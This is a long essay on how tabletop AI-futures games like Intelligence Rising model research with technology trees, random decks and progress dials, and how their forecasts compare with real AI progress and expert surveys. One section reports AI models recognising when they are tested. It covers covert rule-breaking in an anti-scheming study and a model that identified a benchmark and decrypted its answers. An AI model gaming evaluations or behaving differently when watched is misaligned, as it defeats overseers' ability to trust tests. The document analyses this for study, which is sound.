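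To avoid this, a facilitator could roll before the game for the turn on which each outside discovery happens, write down the result and show it to players afterwards, but players could then no longer affect the date. As a compromise, the facilitator could delay the discovery by one turn whenever players persuaded an outside company to stop its research.

### Hiding the later part of the tree

A designer can keep the links between technologies fixed but hide where they lead. Sid Meier's Alpha Centauri (1999), a game about settlers on another planet, has a blind research option in which players choose general priorities, such as exploration or conquest, and the game picks the specific technology. The tree is the same in every game, so experienced players can make good guesses about what comes next.

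That is less of a problem for Intelligence Rising, because most groups probably play it only once. First-time players cannot tell a hidden tree from a random one, so the designers could create much of the same uncertainty just by covering the later levels.

Hiding the tree would change how teams judge a race. In the earlier example with a one-in-two chance of success per turn, a team with four turns left had a 69% chance of completing at least two steps and a 31% chance of completing at least three. If the team could not see the tree and thought it equally likely that two or three steps remained, it would put its chance of finishing at 50%. Its rivals would face the same uncertainty, even if they knew exactly how many steps it had completed.

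Hiding the top of the tree could help or hinder cooperation. Players who cannot count the remaining steps would find it harder to recognise a common threat and agree on a response. But a company that cannot tell whether its next advance is the last has a reason to start safety research sooner. Facilitators could cover the top level in half of their games and compare when agreements and safety research began.

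### Changing the tree between games

Civilization VI (2016) has an optional mode that hides and rearranges the technology tree. Civilopedia's *Tech and Civic Shuffle Mode* explains that the mode shuffles technologies within their historical eras and gives them new costs and prerequisites. All players in a game have the same shuffled tree, and they cannot see a technology until they have earned one of its prerequisites.

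Shuffling a technology tree removes false links, such as the alphabet rule in Civilization IV that did not fit Chinese history, but it also removes true ones. In an AI game, a full shuffle might make players build a software agent before a language model, which would surprise them without teaching them anything about AI.

Randomising only the links that researchers dispute would make more sense. In the six-node example, the facilitator could toss a coin before each game to decide whether the world simulator leads to the automated researcher. Suppose a team works on one node at a time, with a 50% chance of completing it each turn. If the link exists, the team needs three nodes and has a 50% chance of finishing within five turns. Without the link, it needs five nodes and has a 3% chance.

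The chance would average about 27% across many games, but each group would play in a world where the automated researcher was either fairly close or far away. The facilitator would therefore have to reveal the coin toss afterwards and explain how the other result would have changed the game. Otherwise players might mistake one possible answer to an open question for the expected future.

### Technologies that may not exist

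Some games leave out certain technologies at random. In Sword of the Stars (2006), a game of space conquest, the chance that a player can research many of the technologies depends on the player's species. The game designer Derek Paxton describes a similar rule for a fantasy game in Stardock's Elemental series, where masterwork armour has a 25% chance of being in a player's tree. He enjoys looking through the tree at the start of a new game, and says that what he finds may change his research plans.

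Paxton's players can therefore see from the start what is missing. An AI game would probably need to hide this, because researchers usually have to try an approach to learn whether it works. If players could see the gaps, they would not waste effort on dead ends, and that wasted effort is one of the main things ordinary technology trees already leave out.

The designer must also choose between one draw for everybody and a separate draw for each team. Suppose an AI technology has a 25% chance of being available. With one shared draw, it is available in 25% of games. If four teams have separate draws, at least one of them can build it in 68% of games.

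A shared draw suits a question about nature, such as whether simulators can ever lead to automated research, because the answer is the same for every laboratory. Separate draws suit skills and knowledge that differ between laboratories. If a designer uses separate draws for a question about nature, dangerous technologies will appear too often, and players will learn too little from one another's failures.

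With the uncertain card, a rival's failures can also be evidence about whether the breakthrough is possible. Suppose one coin toss decides whether the card is in both laboratories' decks or in neither, and each laboratory has drawn ten cards without finding it. A laboratory that knows only its own results puts the chance that the breakthrough is possible at one in three. If the two share their results, the chance falls to one in five. Players would therefore have a reason to publish their failures, or to spy on a rival who kept them secret.

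### Invention as an urn

Nick Bostrom uses a similar image in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make from common materials. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

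Bostrom thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball so far mainly through luck. How much the harmless draws should reassure us depends on what we know about the deck or urn. If players know that a deck of 20 contains one disastrous card, each harmless draw makes that card more likely to come next. But nobody knows how many black balls the urn contains, if any.

Suppose somebody starts out believing that every possible share of black balls is equally likely, and the urn is so large that removing a few balls does not noticeably change the share. After ten harmless draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1 in 12, and after a hundred it is 1 in 102. In this model harmless draws are reassuring, but these odds make them look more reassuring than they are, because a civilisation that had drawn a black ball might not be around to count.

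People also have some choice over what they draw from the urn. Bostrom's policy of differential technological development depends on people being able to pursue some inventions before others. Choosing from three cards in Stellaris is closer to this than drawing a single card, since a player can leave a worrying card in the deck. That card can still come up again later, and a rival may take it.

The biggest difference from real AI progress is that a designer has written every card in the deck. A deck of 20 can be shuffled into about 2.4 billion billion orders, but each contains the same 20 advances. Players may not know when an advance will come, or whether it will come at all, but it will always be one the designer thought of. The same is true of shuffled or hidden trees.

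Even games designed to continue past the end of their technology lists add technologies similar to those already on them. Paradox's designer expected players to obtain most of the ordinary technologies eventually, so Stellaris also generates improvements, such as slightly better lasers. These can keep a long game interesting, but a player who already has lasers knows roughly what better ones will do.

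In Innovation, a card game about the history of technology, the game can end when a player tries to draw a card from beyond the information age. Inverse speculates that this may be the designer's comment on the singularity. An expansion added more inventions, including chopsticks, perfume and soap, but players can still draw only inventions that someone has already thought of and printed. The designer of an AI game could shuffle in a few blank cards, but somebody would have to decide during play what they meant.

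## Abilities that nobody listed

Shuffling or hiding a technology tree can surprise the players, but the tree still contains only advances its designer thought of. If the designer of the six-node game never thought of a model that learns a new task from a few examples, no team could research that ability or know it was missing. A listed advance can also have effects the designer did not foresee, such as students using a language model to write their essays. The set of players can be incomplete too, for example if every team represents a government or a large company and the next important system comes from a start-up.

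Missing a route does less harm, because players at least know that the ability at the end of it may arrive.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a reason to think that no such list can be complete. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked historicism, his name for the belief that a science of history could predict how societies will develop. According to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he had worked out the main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. He later added what he considered a proof. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

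The argument depends mostly on its middle step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Anyone who could fully describe next year's discovery today would already have made it.

Popper's argument also covers the discovery of Neptune, though it looks like a counterexample. The astronomers Adams and Leverrier calculated an unseen planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Galle found it there. But their calculation was already most of the discovery, and by Popper's argument nobody could have predicted the calculation.

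The argument rules out knowing in advance how a future invention works, but not naming it. People talked about flying machines long before anybody could build one, and a designer can likewise put an automated researcher on a tree without knowing how to make one. But the designer cannot know that the list is complete, because that would require knowing that no future idea will lead to an ability missing from it.

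A designer might answer that the tree shows only tendencies, as some of Marx's defenders say of his theory. Mises Wire mentions this defense in its discussion of Popper but sets it aside. Popper thought that a trend could not support a firm prediction, because it may change when the conditions behind it change. A designer who extends recent progress along a research track is therefore assuming that those conditions, such as rising spending on computing power, will last.

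### Kauffman on possibilities nobody can state in advance

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) make a stronger claim about evolution in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Physicists begin by defining a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. Two planets orbiting the Sun can move so irregularly that nobody can predict their paths, yet every position they might reach is already in the phase space. Longo and colleagues argue that in evolution the phase space itself keeps changing, because organisms acquire functions that nobody could have named beforehand.

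Their argument depends on the uses of things, which Kauffman illustrates with a screwdriver in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013). A screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, and unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order. He concludes that no procedure can list them all or search for a new one. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) gives an unlikely example, in which somebody ties the screwdriver to a stick, spears fish with it and rents it out for 5% of the catch. It adds that technological innovations are very often new uses of this kind. An engineering story, which may be embellished, fits the pattern. The inventors of a tractor mounted its heavy engine on one chassis after another, and each one broke, until somebody noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to be the chassis.

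Kauffman's conclusion does not quite follow. A computer could print every possible 500-character paragraph, and the printout would include every use that somebody could describe in that length. Nearly all of it would be gibberish, but somebody would still have to find out which of the described uses worked. So recognising the good possibilities may be harder than listing them. *Biocosmology* (2022) offers a more cautious version, in which predicting how biological complexity will develop is at least a "pragmatic impossibility", and that is still a problem for a game designer with a few months and a few colleagues.

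Kauffman calls everything one step from the present state the adjacent possible. In a game, this is the set of nodes that a team can research this turn. Completing one opens others that were already printed further along the tree. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) describes systems in which each step creates possibilities that nobody could have listed beforehand.

The idea that inventions behave like this rests partly on an analogy with evolution. Evolution has no foresight, while engineers often decide what they want years before they can make it. A technology tree should therefore be better at listing what people are trying to build than what they will discover by accident.

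### Categories instead of a complete list

A designer can also reply that a game needs useful categories, not a complete list. Longo and colleagues themselves provide some support for this by noting that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar eyes. A list that included "an organ that forms images" before either eye existed would have covered both.

A category is useful if players would respond in the same way to everything in it. A defence minister may not care which method a rival's software uses to find security flaws, so one node for automated vulnerability discovery can stand for many inventions. Broad categories work less well when an invention changes some other part of the game. A node called "language model" could cover a system that behaves differently when it is being tested, but the name would give players no reason to doubt the tests. Recent AI research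 has produced both kinds of surprise.

### Abilities found in finished models

In the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, the model could attempt a new case without further training. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly this way, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of these sums right.

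This wasn't a complete surprise to OpenAI, whose earlier model GPT-2 had shown weaker signs of it. Its effect on everything else was harder to foresee. In a typical technology tree, each application is a separate project. A team with a 70% chance of completing its current project each turn would need about seven turns on average to research five applications one after another. If one model can do all five from examples, the team needs no further turns, and neither does any customer with access to the model.

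People discovered step-by-step reasoning in models they were already using. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems raised an existing OpenAI model's accuracy on one set of problems from about 18% to 79%, without retraining. A game in which abilities arrive only when a team completes a project can't represent this kind of discovery. Step-by-step reasoning later became an ordinary research track, and by late 2024 OpenAI was selling models trained specifically to reason at length.

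Researchers disagree about how sudden such abilities are. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, an improvement nobody could have predicted from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. For example, if a test gives credit for a five-digit sum only when every digit is right, and the digits are independent, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden jump in the score.

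| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

In one large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the apparently sudden abilities occurred under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

If they are right, a designer could use smoother measurements to estimate when a listed ability will arrive. The measurements would not help the designer find unlisted abilities, since somebody has to think of an ability before anyone can measure it. The change would also still seem quite sudden to the people affected, such as an accountant, who cannot use a sum with one wrong digit.

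### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that a user needs. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

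However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they did so more often after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests, but the experiment could not show how much.

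A system's ability to recognise tests could have a large effect on a game. Suppose players think a new system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and they have a test that a safe system always passes and an unsafe one fails 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is unsafe drops from 50% to 17%. If an unsafe system recognises the test half the time and then behaves well, it fails only 40% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to 38%. If it always recognises the test, the chance stays at 50% after a pass. A treaty that depends on testing would then be much weaker, even though the technology tree was the same.

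*Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes testing the model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. On two of the questions, the model guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, then found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. A designer might have listed searching the web and writing code as separate nodes, but using them together to defeat the test was a new use.

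People could have imagined test recognition, since Bostrom had discussed in *Superintelligence* an AI that behaves well only while it is weak. But the ability is hard to place on a technology tree because nobody is likely to choose it as a project. It would fit better among the "concerns" that come with some applications in Intelligence Rising. A card could lower the value of every safety test after a certain level of language technology, but only if somebody had thought of the card beforehand.

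### What Intelligence Rising's designers missed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they did not specifically anticipate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 or the surge of interest that followed, but they had modelled a sudden boom in AI products. This is a point in favour of modelling broad categories of events, and they report that they could soon revise their picture of AI progress and redirect their work. They say they were still emotionally unprepared for so much progress arriving in a product with little warning.

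The general category left out the important effect that products can have on how seriously governments take AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the American, British and European governments paid more attention to AI risk after ChatGPT and campaigns about that risk. But in their games, AI only occasionally decided an American presidential election, and then near the end. A product card that only adds to a company's budget doesn't make a government take AI seriously unless the players or the facilitator add that effect themselves.

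The more serious omission was start-ups as actors. The game followed large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups were developing the most innovative technologies and the best products. Start-ups appeared only as shock events that the facilitator announced, so they could not hire a rival's researchers, lobby a president or break a promise.

Microsoft partly stood in for OpenAI. The designers chose it mainly because it had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. Treating the two companies as one team means the game needs one fewer team, but it also means players cannot act out a split between them.

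The designers had some evidence for keeping the number of teams small. In the early freeform games, they found that teams with no advanced AI research, and no authority over it, had few options and rarely changed the outcome. That result doesn't apply to a start-up with a leading laboratory. Each extra team also takes up a lot of a half-hour turn, because four teams can form six pairs for private talks and five can form ten. The option to play OpenAI or DeepSeek, available by 2025, lets players run such a start-up without making the game longer.

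Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention companies such as Mistral AI and Meta that release models for anyone to use, and the efforts of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to raise trillions of dollars. The game can already represent part of the open release of models, because a team can publish its research. Altman's fundraising depended on one person's ambitions, and players can improvise that sort of thing better than a designer can list it.

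### Blank nodes and wild cards

A designer can estimate how many advances a technology tree is missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two people each list 40 future AI advances without consulting one another, and 20 appear on both lists. If the lists are independent samples, the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 20 = 80. The two lists together contain 60 different advances, so about 20 are missing from both. In practice the lists would not be independent, because AI researchers read the same papers and expect similar things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes advances that neither person could have thought of.

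The simplest way to leave room for unlisted abilities is a blank node, which has a place on the tree and a cost but no content until a team completes it. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* defends something similar in a computer model of how tools and other artefacts evolve. The commentary argues that users of the model can legitimately propose new attributes for an object as long as they state their reasons beforehand. Otherwise they could add whatever produced the result they wanted.

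A blank node has the same weakness. If the facilitator chooses its content after seeing who completed it, the choice will probably reflect what the story seems to need. Players also have little reason to spend talent on an unknown reward unless the designer guarantees them something, and a guaranteed point of budget makes the node much like any other product.

Since designers can't list every future ability, it might work better to list the game's rules, which they already know, that an unexpected advance could change. In Intelligence Rising, an advance could change a project's odds, reveal a secret allocation, weaken a safety measure or give an outside company its own laboratory. The facilitator would roll to pick one of these changes, and the players would then invent an advance that could plausibly cause it. This would test how teams cope when something they relied on stops working. It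 would not show which surprises are likely, and players whose careful plan failed because of a roll might reasonably feel cheated.

Wild cards, prepared events outside the players' control, can also bring in things that do not belong on a technology tree, such as a merger, a scandal or a new company. They are easy to write and take a minute to read out. Drawing them at random has the same problems as any random deck, and a designer still has to think of each one. A wild card is usually over in one turn, which is why the start-ups in Intelligence Rising ended up as shocks instead of rivals.

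### Advances that players propose

Players can supply what the designer left out. In the early structured games, Avin and colleagues found that some players were happy to innovate "around" the research system by proposing new products or founding new organisations. They do not say how often this happened or whether any of the proposals later entered the tree. However, the mechanism for computing power did begin as a participant's request.

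A game could make such proposals a regular part of play. A team would name an ability, describe what it does, and say which completed nodes it builds on. Another team would give the best reason why it might fail, and the facilitator would set the odds. If each of four teams made one proposal per turn and each proposal took five minutes to settle, proposals would fill 20 minutes of a half-hour turn, so limiting each team to one proposal per game would be more practical.

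Proposals also tend to favour whoever makes them. Military wargames sometimes use a white cell, one or more people whose only job is to judge players' actions. This can reduce suspicion of the facilitator, but for a game with about ten players, even two extra judges would be a noticeable expense.

What players propose also depends on who is playing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds tended to focus on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought more about government and markets. Players often resisted a scenario in which one company became rich enough to control the future, although the facilitators thought it plausible and compared it with the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. A group is unlikely to propose an idea on its own if it rejects that idea when the facilitator suggests it.

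### Full freeform play

Players have the most freedom when a game has no list of abilities. Avin and colleagues told players in their unstructured games to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. With eight players each taking one action per turn for five turns, that would be about four of the 40 actions.

The project ran more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each, and the unstructured games covered at least 21 topics. Some of these, such as AI and religion or new social movements, would be difficult to fit on a technology tree. But all 21 are applications of AI, responses to it or consequences for society, and none is a new way of building it. This suggests freeform play is better at finding unlisted effects of AI than unlisted advances in it, although the published list of topics is incomplete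 and the descriptions are short.

The same variety made patterns hard to find. Avin and colleagues say that a single game often touched on five or more topics. If 30 games each covered exactly five of the 21 topics, each topic would come up about seven times on average, but each of the 210 possible pairs would come up only once or twice. That is too few to tell whether secret research tends to lead to espionage, or unemployment to unrest.

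Freeform play is also limited, by the facilitator's picture of the world instead of the designer's list. A facilitator who had never thought of a model recognising that it was being tested would not have introduced that ability. Players could have suggested it, but the facilitator would still have decided whether it worked. In his survey *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) notes that people have often been wrong about which tasks would be easy for machines. He also lists role-play's strong dependence on the available expertise and facilitation skills as a limitation.

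Preparation also takes a lot of time. In some freeform games, the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to discuss their role and the questions that interested them. For eight players, that takes two to four hours.

Intelligence Rising kept freeform policy actions alongside its tree, so players can respond to AI in ways the designers never considered, but they mostly respond to advances the designers chose. When a new ability appears in the real world, the facilitator can mention it in the story, but teams cannot research it until somebody adds a card for it.

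Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that professional wargamers have a quicker method, using short decision games to develop longer exercises. A designer who read about test recognition, for example, could spend an hour asking a few officials what they would do if they learned that a rival's model had recognised its safety tests. If they would respond differently to an ordinary failed test, the ability would deserve its own card.

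## How well the trees have matched AI progress

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game mechanics and technology tree of Intelligence Rising in 2020 and left the tree almost unchanged for four years, so we can judge it as a forecast. They call the mechanics and tree "a surprisingly reasonable approximation" of AI progress up to 2024.

By 2024 they had also concluded, "to our chagrin", that the game's deliberately fast pace was closer to actual events than their own median estimates.

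### Judging the designers' claims

The main point in the designers' favour is that they chose the tree more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they could not have drawn it to fit. They also kept the core rules the same throughout the 43 games. The two lines of research they picked turned out to matter, though a designer in 2020 could reasonably have included a track for robotics, or for systems that combine deep learning with explicit rules.

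However, the designers judged their own work and published no score. They do not say which nodes arrived early, late or in the wrong order, so nobody else can check the judgement. People who look back at a forecast tend to remember the parts that came true, and broad node names make this easier because many different systems could count as a "General Language Model".

Some of the early nodes also described things that already existed. OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user typed, in 2019, so the Prompt Continuation card was hardly a prediction even if the designers wrote it in 2020. They may have written it later, since the slides that show the card are undated.

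AI progress up to 2024 tests only the lower part of the tree, not the upper levels, where players build dangerous systems. Each turn covers two years, so a game that began in 2020 would have finished its second turn by 2024. If a lane advances at most one level per turn, a team could have completed at most two of the four levels by then.

The dice also make the pace hard to check. With a 70% chance of completing a level each turn, a team would have completed two levels after four years in 49% of games, one level in 42% and none in 9%. Real progress of either one or two levels would therefore have fit the game. At the same odds, a team would reach radically transformative AI in about 2031 on average, so the game's most important date is still in the future.

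The designers chose the game's fast pace for its effect on players. Their actual forecast was slower and, by their own account, less accurate. The game's accuracy about pace is therefore better evidence that thoughtful people underestimated AI progress around 2020 than that the designers knew how to predict it. In March 2025, Axios reported that the state of the art was changing faster than the game's makers could keep up with.

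### The two lanes joined

In 2020, language models and reinforcement learning looked like fairly separate fields. Language models learned by predicting text, while the best-known reinforcement learning systems learned to play games such as Go. The designers gave each field its own research track.

Companies were already combining reinforcement learning with language models when ChatGPT appeared, using it to train the models to give the kind of answers people preferred. From late 2024 they used it on a much larger scale, rewarding models for solving problems in mathematics and programming, and later for completing long tasks with software tools.

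*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives two examples of the results. On ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained in the new way, scored 87.5%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 scored 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported a verified score of 97.5% for that model on the original ARC-AGI test.

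The designers can fairly say that both their lanes mattered. Reinforcement learning received much less public attention than language models in 2023, and a designer drawing a new tree that year might have dropped it. But the published descriptions of the game mention no links between the lanes. If there are none, a team could reach the top of the reinforcement learning lane without any language research. The leading companies have instead trained language models first and then applied reinforcement learning to them.

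A designer could represent this with one cross-link, for example by making the second level of language research a prerequisite for the second level of reinforcement learning. That would cut the number of orders in which a team can complete the two lanes from 70 to 35.

The cross-link would also change the race. Suppose a team wants the third level of reinforcement learning, works on one level at a time and has a 70% chance of completing that level each turn. With separate lanes, the team needs three levels and takes 4.3 turns on average. With the cross-link, it needs five levels and takes 7.1 turns, almost six years longer. A company that had ignored language research would be much further behind than it thought.

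Avin and colleagues could have added an arrow of this kind to the branching chart they drew in 2019, before the switch to research tracks.

### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers provide a larger test of whether people can put future advances in order. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The questions included 32 specific milestones, and at least 24 researchers gave dates for each one. The table lists five of these milestones and the date by which researchers thought AI had an even chance of reaching each.

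| Milestone | Even chance by about |
|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 |
| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 |

Researchers in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry before it could write essays, but essays came earlier than they had predicted and laundry took longer. Students were using ChatGPT for their homework soon after its release in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from the autumn of 2023, in which folding laundry was still among the tasks expected within the next ten years.

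The forecasts for mathematics were probably wrong by decades. General language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Neither result is equivalent to the last milestone in the table, which requires a system that chooses its own theorems and routinely proves publishable ones. But few people would now expect that milestone to take until 2059.

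Researchers did better on average than these examples suggest. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) uses a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21 on the milestones as of February 2023. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything 1.5 times later, and 0.29 if 1.5 times sooner.

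Their pace was thus about right up to early 2023, but the score is weak evidence that they had the order right. A forecaster who expects essays too late and laundry too soon can still get the overall pace right, because the two errors can cancel out. The score is also only slightly better than 0.25. Levermore acknowledges that his decisions about which milestones had arrived were somewhat subjective. When he later changed his mind about two of them, the score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21.

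One of the two was StarCraft, a computer strategy game at which AI was supposed to beat the best human players. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but that doesn't show it could beat the best.

Other forecasters clearly underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was about 50%. AI experts had underestimated progress even more. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite similar results, and their own median estimates were also slow.

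### Expert forecasts that break their own links

Researchers' forecasts can also contradict one another in ways that a technology tree would not allow. In a 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. AI research is one of those tasks, so machines should be able to do it by then. Yet respondents from every continent expected automating the job of AI researcher to take at least 80 years.

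A similar problem appeared in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation seems to be made of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The difference may come from the wording, or from respondents thinking of physical work when they read about occupations.

A technology tree would make these contradictions easy to see. If a designer drew an arrow from "all tasks" to "AI researcher", nobody could date the second node before the first, and a gap of decades between them would look strange. The designer would then have to ask the experts what they thought was missing between the two.

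The surveys also show that researchers' forecasts for the end of a tree are only weakly connected to their forecasts for the nodes before it. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the expected dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. In a tree, the date of a final node that depended on those tasks could not move so far unless the designer also changed its links or the time needed for the last step. The researchers probably changed their general impression of AI after ChatGPT without recalculating from particular advances.

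Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11. They had also moved in both directions over a longer period. In 2016, researchers expected a system that could work out the physical laws of a virtual world by about 2031, and one that could prove publishable theorems by about 2059. In 2023 they expected these in about 2035 and 2045, so the gap between them had shrunk from 28 years to 10. Some of this change could come from surveying different people, although *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents, whose forecasts for several near-term milestones had also moved earlier.

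Surveys of this kind ask for dates but not for the links between milestones. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to collect both in *Artificial Canaries*. Experts list milestones that might come before a major change, then work together on a causal graph that shows which milestones lead to which others. They illustrated the method with the harms of language models and progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

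These maps of AI milestones are meant to find early warning signs, and a milestone that leads to many others is a good one to watch. This makes the maps closer to a technology tree than the surveys are, but they are harder to score because they mainly show which milestones depend on others. An arrow between two milestones can be right even if both arrive twenty years late. A fair test would look for a milestone that arrived while one it supposedly depends on was still missing.

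### Levels and dials instead of nodes

Researchers are better at estimating general progress than at ordering particular advances, so a designer could drop the nodes and track progress with a number. AI researchers use several such measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

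Intelligence Rising's numbered levels are partway between these measures and a tree of separate nodes. A team's level, such as Language 2, shows roughly how advanced it is, but each level also contains particular products and capabilities. Replacing the levels with a progress dial would leave only the number, which teams would raise by investing talent.

If the dial is a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every six months, it doubles four times in a two-year turn. It would reach 16 hours after one turn, 256 hours after two and about 4,100 hours after three, or roughly two years of full-time work. If it doubled once a year, it would reach only 64 hours after three turns. The designer still has to guess, but only one number, which players can see and dispute. A facilitator could also start each session from the latest measurement, whereas a technology tree would need new cards.

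A dial avoids false links between technologies. For example, no player can conclude that software agents must come before simulators, because the game contains neither. The dial also avoids the problem of missing abilities, and it is easy to explain to officials without a technical background.

But a dial removes the specific capabilities and research routes that a treaty or budget would cover, so players have no node to ban or route to close. A defence minister who hears that a rival's dial has risen from 16 hours to 256 does not know whether the rival can now find security flaws or design proteins, which call for different responses. A dial also has no dead ends, since it only rises or, after a bad roll, stays where it is.

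Averages can also hide sudden changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, as arithmetic did once people prompted models to work step by step.

A game could represent both patterns by letting a dial control the odds of separate nodes. For example, once a team's time horizon passed 40 hours, the facilitator could roll each turn for a one-in-three chance that the team's model gained the ability to find security flaws by itself. The team would wait three turns on average, but would get the ability on the first roll 33% of the time and wait more than four turns 20% of the time. The designer would no longer need to put the abilities in a fixed order, but someone would still have to list them.

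Benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress. FrontierMath's hardest tier now barely distinguishes between the best models, because the strongest one solves nearly everything in it. A dial based on a fixed set of tasks would stop moving when the game became most interesting. The designer would have to extend it beyond anything researchers had measured, so the top of the dial would be as speculative as the top of a tree.

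The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario AI 2027, runs a tabletop exercise. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, groups can ask to run it by filling in a form, but the organisation does not appear to have published the rules, so it is hard to say how the exercise handles research. The AI 2027 scenario describes AI's help with research as a multiplier, the speed of progress with AI compared with the speed without it. In a game that used a multiplier of three, a laboratory would do six years' worth of research in one two-year turn. This would let a lead grow quickly, unlike a tree with fixed odds at every level.

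### A test for a technology tree

A designer could test a tree's accuracy by saving a dated copy that nobody can edit and scoring it some years later. Each node would need a precise description and a predicted date, preferably the years by which the designer gives it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening.

The dates experts give for AI milestones depend on how the designer asks for them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which a milestone would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the two groups put the 50% chance 17 and 34 years away, respectively. A designer collecting dates from several experts should therefore ask both ways and report both answers.

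Descriptions of developments in a game need to be precise enough for people to agree later on whether they have happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they assumed in their games that the Taiwanese company TSMC would be making chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027, but by 2024 they thought 2028 more likely. TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona plant around the end of 2024. Whether the games were too optimistic depends on which plant and which chips the designers had in mind.

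The people who score the tree should not be its designers. Before they see it, they should list the advances that mattered during the period. They could then give it three separate scores.

**Coverage** is the share of advances on the judges' list that have a node in the tree. A tree with a single node called "better AI" would have 100% coverage, so two judges should match advances to nodes separately, and only matches they both make should count.

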